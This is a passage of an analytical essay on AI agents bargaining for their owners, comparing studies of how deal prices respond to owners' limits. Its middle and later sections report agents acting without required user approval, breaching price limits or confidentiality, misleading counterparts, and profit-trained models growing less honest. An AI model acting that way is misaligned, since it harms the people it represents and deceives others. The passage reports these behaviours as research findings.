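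The figure of 63 per cent is reliable only if it comes from prompts that the regression was not fitted to, because an embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers, and a regression on that many can fit chance differences as well as real ones. The figure also covers everything in a prompt, so it can't show whether the opening price, the pace of concessions or the friendliness of the wording made the difference. Some writers may have added a limit of their own, such as never paying more than $20,500. That limit would be a tactic in this experiment, because the writer still gained from any price below $22,000.

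The outside options never changed, so the experiment tests wording and strategy, not how prices respond to limits. An even split at $20,000 could come from the limits or from habit, since $20,000 is a round number and the middle of the $18,000 to $22,000 range that participants were given from a used-car guide. The existing prompts would make a good test because their writers had to produce a playbook that could handle different values of the negotiation parameters. The researchers could raise the trade-in price to $19,000, leave the guide range alone and run the same prompts again. If the trade-in price works as a limit in the Nash formula, the even split would move to $20,500. A pair that settles on $20,000 by habit would stay there. The size of the price change might also vary between writers, which could show whether machine fluency includes getting an agent to take account of a limit.

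According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, the agents shared code, which suggests but doesn't establish that both sides used the same model. The results may therefore apply to same-model pairs, but they don't show how same-model pairs differ from mixed-model pairs.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions*. Most of the tension goes away because the two studies compared different things. Anthropic classified people as aggressive or not aggressive, while *Agentic Interactions* used the whole text of each prompt. One participant in Project Deal told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A prompt for the Camry might tell the buyer's agent to open at $18,200, go up by no more than $200 at a time and stop at $19,500. Both are aggressive, but only the prompt for the Camry states which offers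 to make. If such details are what changes prices, the whole text will explain a lot of the differences in price, while the label "aggressive" will explain very little.

The prompts in Project Deal were probably also more alike. Anthropic prepared them from short interviews that followed much the same format, and the owners could not test or revise them. The people who wrote prompts for the Camry could do both, and they earned more if their prompts worked.

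The goods also matter. Only the prompts and chance varied in the Camry sale, so the prompts were bound to explain much of any variation. Project Deal's goods ranged from ping-pong balls to a snowboard. If good wording improves a price by 5 per cent, it is worth $1,000 on the Camry, a quarter of the surplus. On an average item in Project Deal it is worth about $1, and the margin of error for aggressive buyers was nearly $4 either way, so Project Deal could easily have missed the effect.

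The two studies also differ on whether the model matters. Opus agents in Project Deal got better prices than Haiku agents, but Imas reports in his slides for *Agentic Interactions* that better models made little difference. These findings are compatible if the better model in the Camry sale replaced the weaker one on both sides. A stronger agent can take more of the surplus from a weaker one, but two equally strong agents can't both get more than half. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both used Opus, though the comparison is rough because these averages cover different goods. An advantage that exists only when the two sides use different models can't be used to predict how deals between two copies of one model will turn out.

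Project Swap corrects one weakness of Project Deal by having Anthropic vary the agents' instructions, instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books. Afterwards, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

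That is stronger evidence than Project Deal's, but such a ranking depends on which models and which instructions are compared. Replacing a strong model with a much weaker one is a larger change than adding a sentence about style. The prompts for the Camry differed in nearly everything their writers could control. Quite possibly, a general request for tough bargaining does little, a detailed plan does a lot, and a weak model carries out either one badly.

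None of the three studies changed a principal's limit while holding everything else fixed. In Project Deal, each seller's minimum stayed the same in all four runs. In the Camry sale, everyone had the same outside options, and what mattered to the owners in Project Swap was mainly their taste in books. The evidence on the other kinds of instruction is uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Evidence from the three studies |
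|---|---|
| Limit | None varied it separately. |
| Target | Higher asking prices went with higher sale prices in Project Deal, but the goods differed too. |
| Tactic | The whole prompt mattered a great deal in *Agentic Interactions*, which probably includes tactics. A general request to be aggressive had no detectable effect in Project Deal. |
| Tone | An agent in Project Deal followed an unusual tone closely. Its effect on prices is unknown. |

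The camera sales by Oh and colleagues are better evidence on targets, because the researchers set the first asking price themselves and found that a higher one raised the average price. However, the results don't separate same-model pairs from other pairs.

Price also can't always show whether an agent followed its instructions. One seller in Project Deal wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, and said he wanted to help people take up hobbies. If his agent sold his things cheaply, it may have done exactly what he asked, even though the result would look bad if measured only in dollars.

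### Ignored or never told

An agent can fail its principal because it didn't act on an instruction or because it never received the relevant information, and the final deal doesn't show which happened. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had guessed his taste very well but presumably didn't know he had the snowboard. The interviews were short and often produced little detail, and the agents couldn't ask their owners questions afterward.

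Project Swap measured this lack of information. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with their agent's. The agent's order matched its owner's on 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but random guessing would match on 50 per cent, so the chat provided only about a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. If the two rankings are related as normally distributed scores would be, the agent's favourite would on average be about its owner's fourth choice, while a book picked at random would on average rank between fifth and sixth.

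An agent that follows such a ranking perfectly can still make bad trades. If it is offered random swaps and accepts whenever it ranks the new book higher, about 39 per cent of the swaps it accepts will leave its owner with a book they like less.

The following calculation separates the two kinds of failure. Let a be the share of pairs on which the agent's ranking matches its owner's, and q the share of choices in which the agent acts on its own ranking. If the two kinds of error are independent, the agent makes the choice its owner would have made with probability

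aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

The second term covers the cases where the agent misunderstood its owner but failed to act on the misunderstanding. Suppose a is 0.61 and q is 0.8, so the agent acts against its own ranking one time in five. It makes the right choice 57 per cent of the time. Making the agent perfectly consistent raises this only to 61 per cent, while giving it the owner's full ranking raises it to 80 per cent. When an agent knows little about its owner, making it more consistent doesn't help much. The value of q is invented, but the calculation fits Anthropic's finding that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know, not because they traded badly.

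In other cases the agents do have the information. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which agents receive the user's limit, a price they may accept without asking, and rules about which documents need the user's approval. The open-weight models tested bargain with a script rather than with copies of themselves. Across all models, 48 per cent of agreements breached at least one duty to the user, such as keeping to the limit or keeping it confidential. The rate for individual models ranged from 18 to 96 per cent.

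Missing information can't explain most of this. A simple rule-based program that read only what the agents could see got the right outcome without a breach in 92 per cent of scenarios, compared with 75 per cent for the best model. The program's author knew how the scenarios had been generated, so 92 per cent is an upper reference point. Some breaches are less clear-cut, because only 47 per cent of the situations include an explicit ban on mentioning a particular private fact. Agents most clearly disregarded their instructions when they needed the user's approval and went ahead without it, which happened in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model.

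Liu also has the user set a stricter limit at the third turn in 30 per cent of situations, and the benchmark records any deal that meets the old limit but not the new one. The agent has been given the new limit, so such a deal is a failure to act on information it has. The same test would work with two copies of one model. The owner of the motorcycle could raise her minimum from $1,000 to $1,400 after the first offers, and the tester could compare the outcome with negotiations in which she doesn't.

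Asking owners whether they are satisfied does not reliably reveal either kind of failure. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, although owners with Haiku agents got worse prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

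Imas compares a prompt to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write instructions for every situation and the model has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. If two owners say almost nothing about price and their agents are copies of one model, both agents will fill the gap in much the same way. They may settle on the model's default price without disregarding anything they were told. The price then looks anchored because the instructions were short.

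To tell the difference, a tester needs a record of what each owner wants, separate from the prompt, as Anthropic had with the book rankings. For the motorcycle, the tester could ask many owners for their true minimum before the interview, then compare it with the figure in the agent's prompt. Suppose the figure in the prompt rises by 40 cents for each extra dollar in the owner's true minimum, perhaps because many owners give vague answers. If the price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar in the prompt, it rises by only 20 cents for each extra dollar in the true minimum. In that case, the agents are following their prompts as closely as the Nash formula predicts, and the interview needs to improve.

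## Finding why a deal fails to respond, and correcting it

If the owner's true minimum is in the prompt and the price still doesn't follow it, the problem lies in how the agents bargain. An agent may treat its limit as a target, base its opening offer on a market price or a fixed multiple, split the difference, concede too quickly, reveal its limit or believe the other side's false claims. The table shows how much the price changes when either side's limit rises by $100, for a simple version of each habit. Under the Nash formula, both figures would be $50.

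| How the agents bargain | Seller's limit rises by $100 | Buyer's limit rises by $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent treats its limit as a target and sells at it | $100 | $0 |
| Both open from a market price, then split the difference | $0 | $0 |
| The seller opens at twice its limit and the buyer at half its own, then they split the difference | $100 | $25 |
| The seller opens at a market price, and the buyer's agent accepts the first price within its limit | $0 | $0 |
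| The buyer's agent reveals its limit, and the seller's agent gets $50 less than that | $0 | $100 |
| The seller's agent always claims a minimum of $1,600, and they settle halfway between that and the buyer's limit | $0 | $50 |

Some of these patterns look alike, so the tester also needs transcripts and a follow-up test.

### Treating the limit as a target

An agent that treats its limit as a target accepts as soon as an offer reaches that limit, so its principal gets almost none of the surplus. Testing the agent against a scripted counterpart can confirm this habit. For example, a scripted buyer could raise its offer by $100 each round, up to $2,000. If the seller's limit is $1,000, an agent with the habit sells at $1,000, while one that bargains holds out for more.

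To stop this, Deng and colleagues stated several times in the prompt that the limit was absolute and that getting close to it was not enough. They also made the agent begin every reply by stating the latest offer and its limit, then comparing them. They report that this eliminated the behaviour except in very rare cases, but they observed this during development and did not measure it in a comparison.

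The new prompt was better suited to keeping agents within the limit than to keeping them from settling at it. In one of the printed negotiations, the seller's agent accepted exactly $1,000 because the offer "meets the minimum acceptable price", so the owner gained nothing. In another, the seller's agent refused $1,000 because it was only the minimum. A prompt that repeats the limit should therefore also state the aim, which is the largest gain above it.

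Smaller models can make the mistake in their first offer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe a sale of 5 kg of salt between two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B. The buyer's agent opened by offering its limit of $6.17. The seller asked $5.50, and the software set the price halfway between the two, at $5.84. The seller's limit was $4.52, so the buyer's opening offer gave away 80 per cent of the surplus.

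### Opening offers and splitting the difference

If the seller opens at s, the buyer opens at b, and they split the difference, the price is (s + b)/2. This formula doesn't include the limits, so openings of $2,000 and $1,000 lead to $1,500 whatever the limits are inside that range. If the seller's limit rises from $1,000 to $1,400 but its agent still opens at $2,000, the price doesn't change. If the agent also raises its opening by $400, the price rises by $200, as the Nash formula predicts. As one side's limit changes, the price always changes half as much as that side's opening offer.

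The tester can therefore first check whether each agent's opening offer changes with its limit. The tester can then have the software make the same opening offers each time while changing only the limits. If the price stays the same, the agents are ignoring their limits in the rest of the negotiation too.

The average ratio of opening price to limit can't replace the first step. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit on average when selling, and the other four models averaged between 1.97 and 2.14 times. Those four may have been doubling their limits, but the averages can't establish this because the limits came from each item's price history. On the Craigslist goods, an agent that ignored its limit and opened in the middle of the historical price range would also have averaged about twice its limit. Changing the limit for the same item would distinguish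 the two habits.

The grocery sales in *Used Car Salesbots?* give more detail on opening offers between two copies of a model. In each of up to six rounds, both agents submitted a price and a written message at the same time, and they had a deal once the bid was at least as high as the ask. Each agent's prompt gave either the other side's exact limit or the range it was drawn from. There were 320 negotiations per model. The next table shows how far the average price was from the Nash price, as a percentage of the surplus, with positive figures favouring the seller.

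| Model on both sides | Both limits known | Only the seller's limit hidden | Only the buyer's limit hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | −21 | +18 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6 | −21 | +15 | −3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | −17 | +13 | +1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | −9 | +17 | +6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −7 | −8 | +15 | +10 |

The two middle columns show that the uninformed side had an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's extreme opening offer.

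A simple habit would produce this pattern. Suppose each agent opens at the most extreme price the other side might accept, and they then split the difference. Take the kilogram of rice, whose full price range ran from $1.20 to $3.00, with limits of $1.65 and $2.55 and therefore a Nash price of $2.10:

- If both limits are known, the seller opens at $2.55 and the buyer at $1.65, and the price is $2.10.
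- If only the seller's limit is hidden, the buyer opens at $1.20 instead, and the price falls to about $1.88.
- If only the buyer's limit is hidden, the seller opens at $3.00, and the price rises to about $2.33.
- If both are hidden, they open at $3.00 and $1.20, and the price is $2.10 again.

The second and third prices differ from the Nash price by 25 per cent of the surplus. That gap is somewhat larger than in the experiment, but it is in the right direction. With both limits hidden, this pair would agree on $2.10 every time, so its slopes would be zero.

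One sale of a loaf of bread between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 fits this closely. The seller's limit was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64, both hidden, so the Nash price was $1.98. According to their private notes, the buyer opened low to be near the seller's likely range, and the seller opened near the top of the buyer's likely range. Their opening offers were $1.50 and $3.20, with a midpoint of $2.35, which is also the middle of the full price range. They agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller 74 per cent of the surplus.

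Five of the printed negotiations between untrained agents lasted more than one round. In four of them, the price was closer to the midpoint of the opening offers than to the Nash price. Most of these examples illustrate extreme honesty or credulity, so they aren't a random sample.

### Conceding too quickly

An agent that concedes quickly makes large steps while the other side hardly moves. If a buyer's agent with a limit of $2,000 opens at $1,000 and gives up two thirds of its remaining room each time, its next bids are about $1,667 and $1,889. A patient seller's agent only has to wait, so the price follows the buyer's limit closely, at the buyer's expense. If the buyer's agent instead accepts the first price within its limit, as some did with large budgets, the price is the seller's opening offer.

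Quick concessions don't necessarily close more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67 per cent of its remaining room per round as a buyer, the most of any model, yet it had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. These averages come mostly from pairs of different models.

To confirm the cause, the tester can run the agent against two scripted sellers with the same limit, one that concedes slowly and one that concedes quickly. An agent that concedes by habit will make nearly the same bids to both. The agents' prompts already told them to make progressively smaller concessions, but that instruction alone did not remove the differences between models.

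### Revealing the limit

If a search of the messages shows that an agent revealed its principal's limit, and the disclosure did harm, the other agent's next offers should move towards that figure. Rerunning the negotiation with the figure removed from the message confirms the effect. A simple correction is to have the software block any message that contains the limit, though an agent can still reveal it in other words.

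Disclosure doesn't always hurt the side that discloses. In a sale of bananas between two copies of GPT-5.2, the buyer's agent bid $1.40, and the seller's agent then truthfully wrote that $1.20 was its bare minimum. The buyer's agent could have held or lowered its bid, but it raised it to $1.55, and they agreed on that price.

If both agents always stated their limits honestly and agreed on the midpoint, the deal would respond to both principals exactly as the Nash formula requires, and no worthwhile sale would fail. Two copies of a truthful model might well achieve this.

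The arrangement fails when only one side is honest. If the seller's minimum is $1,000 and the buyer's maximum is $2,000, honest agents agree on $1,500. If the seller's agent instead claims a minimum of $1,600, the midpoint becomes $1,800. If the buyer's agent states its limit first, the seller's agent can do even better by always claiming a minimum $100 below that limit. The price is then $50 below the buyer's limit, whatever the seller's real minimum is. The price still rises and falls dollar for dollar with the honest buyer's limit, but the buyer gains only $50 from the deal.

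A neutral program could collect both limits and announce only the midpoint, so neither agent could exploit the other's honesty. But each principal would gain by giving the program a false limit, as in the sealed-offer game.

### Believing false claims

In the bread sale, the buyer bid $1.50, and the seller's agent replied that this barely covered the flour and its time, although it could accept as little as $1.32. The seller's agent later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. An agent shows credulity when it repeats such a claim, or concedes because of it, without asking for evidence.

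Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2, one of the tested models, rate the agents' honesty and credulity in every negotiation with at least one hidden limit. They gave it the messages and both true limits, but not the agents' private notes. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant helping the other side even to one's own disadvantage. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring or questioning everything, 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 4 meant complete trust.

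When only one limit was hidden, the informed agents were often misleading, with average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26, and the uninformed agents were a little too trusting, with average credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69.

The informed side got the worse price, even though one would expect this combination to help it. Evidently, an agent can sound credulous without getting a worse price. The paper attributes the prices partly to deception and credulity, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Its other explanation, that the uninformed side's extreme offers influenced the price more than the informed side's claims did, is more convincing.

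To measure how much an agent loses by believing a false claim, researchers can have a scripted counterpart make the same offers with and without the claim. If the price changes only when the claim is present, the agent believed it. Removing free text prevents false claims in words, but the agent may still infer too much from an extreme offer.

### Training on profit

Training can change these habits directly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The model tried many negotiations and adjusted towards those with higher rewards. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero without a deal.

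Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus when the trained buyer knew both sides' price limits and the untrained seller knew only its own. In the reverse case, training only the seller raised the price by 35 per cent with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO. The CISPO-trained seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer's average gain fell from 63 per cent of the surplus to a loss of 3 per cent, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. Honesty ratings fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by 0.44 to 0.72 for trained sellers, although honesty was not part of the reward.

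These tests paired a trained model with its untrained version, so they weren't strictly same-model pairs. In the version mentioned earlier, the model learned both roles by bargaining against itself. With both limits hidden, the price moved in the seller's favour by 15 to 23 per cent of the surplus, and the seller's honesty rating fell by 0.24 to 0.43. When the pair bargained over the same salt as before, the buyer's agent opened at $5.50 instead of at its limit of $6.17, and the seller's agent opened at $7.00. They agreed on $6.50, which was above the buyer's limit and a worse deal for the buyer than the earlier one.

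Profit training therefore replaced one default with another that favoured the seller. The study reports no slopes, so the trained pair may still have responded to changes in the limits.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models as they bargained with GPT-4.1. The table shows the results, in percentages, for negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a deal was possible.

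| Trained agent | Surplus share at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement | Deals at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22 | 41 | 20 | 70 | 86 | 70 |
| 8B seller | 33 | 61 | 32 | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| 14B buyer | 23 | 45 | 22 | 97 | 72 | 96 |
| 14B seller | 39 | 58 | 40 | 97 | 49 | 99 |

The trade-off between surplus share and deal rate appears in every row except the 8B buyer's, where imitation raised both. Reinforcement undid almost all of the gain in surplus share. Multiplying share by deal rate gives a rough average share over all negotiations. Imitation raised this average from 16 to 35 per cent of the surplus for the 8B buyer, but lowered it from 38 to 29 for the 14B seller.

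Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which always gave zero for surplus when a model walked away and more for any profitable deal. That fits the 14B seller, whose average rose from 29 to 40 per cent after reinforcement. It doesn't fully explain why the other three averages fell, because the surplus reward should have favoured their behaviour after imitation. The reward also included points for valid commands and consistent offers, which may have mattered more.

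Another flaw in the reward was that a deal at a loss scored no worse for surplus than walking away. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller accepted a bad deal in 4 per cent of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not negotiated with in training, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals.

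The best evidence that imitation improved responsiveness comes from grouping sales into tiers by the trained agent's price limit. Before training, the 8B buyer got 1.8 per cent of the surplus from o3-mini in the lowest tier, and its share varied by 24.5 percentage points across tiers. After imitation, it got 31.5 per cent in the lowest tier, and the variation shrank to 8.8 points. Reinforcement brought the variation back up to 22.6 points. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the models to make offers in proportion to an item's value.

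As in the tournament, however, the tiers combine an item's value with the principal's limit. An agent that always bid a fixed fraction of the market price would also scale its offers to the item. But it would do badly for buyers whose limits are low for the item, so the improvement in the lowest tier is modest evidence that the 8B buyer did more than that. An agent can also raise its average share by refusing poor deals, without getting better offers. This probably explains part of the 14B seller's gain, but not the 8B buyer's, because its deal rate rose too.

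It is therefore still unclear whether imitation made the agent more responsive or gave it a new fixed habit. To find out, the tester could change only the agent's limit, keeping the item, its price history and the scripted counterpart the same, and compare the slopes before and after imitation. The published tests all used mixed-model pairs. Two copies of the imitation-trained 14B model might fail to agree even more often than one copy did with GPT-4.1, since both would hold out.

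### Computed offers and coded checks

Software can also calculate the offers and leave only the wording to the model. For a pair that splits the difference, there is a simple formula that gives the Nash price. The seller opens a fixed amount k above its limit, and the buyer opens the same amount below its own:

((c + k) + (v − k))/2 = (v + c)/2.

With k = $1,000, a seller's limit of $1,000 and a buyer's limit of $2,000, the seller's agent opens at $2,000, the buyer's agent opens at $1,000, and they agree on $1,500. If the seller's limit rises to $1,400, its agent opens at $2,400 and the price rises to $1,700. Opening at a multiple of the limit doesn't work as well, as the first table shows.

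The formula depends on both sides using the same k. A seller who secretly adds $100 to k raises the price by $50. An agent that knows the formula can also subtract k from the other side's opening offer to work out that side's limit.

Computing every offer can prevent deals. In their 2026 follow-up, Oh and colleagues tested OG-Narrator, which raises the buyer's offers in equal steps from 50 to 100 per cent of its budget. In sales of a single product between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the deal rate was 76.0 per cent when the buyer chose its own offers and 43.8 per cent when they were computed. For six newer buyer models with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the seller, the average deal rate fell from 96.4 to 36.2 per cent. They found that the fixed schedule didn't adapt to the seller, so patient sellers held out and impatient ones left. This is evidence against using a fixed schedule for the whole negotiation,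 but not against computing only the first offer.

A prompt that made the buyer's agent estimate the seller's cost and calculate its own gain did much better, with a deal rate of 99.8 per cent for the Gemini pair. The experiment changed only the buyer's method and didn't measure how prices responded to either limit.

The most reliable way to prevent limit violations is a check in code that blocks any offer or acceptance outside the limit. A check written into the prompt is less reliable. Bergemann and colleagues' prompts required agents to recall their limit and calculate their gain before deciding, but GPT-4.1 still sold below its limit in 2.3 per cent of the listings where no price suited both sides.

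If a pair of agents habitually agrees on $1,500, a coded check can change the price only when $1,500 falls outside the limits. The correlation between prices and limits may therefore rise even though neither agent bargains differently. After adding a check, the tester should measure the slopes again, using only limits that allow the habitual price.
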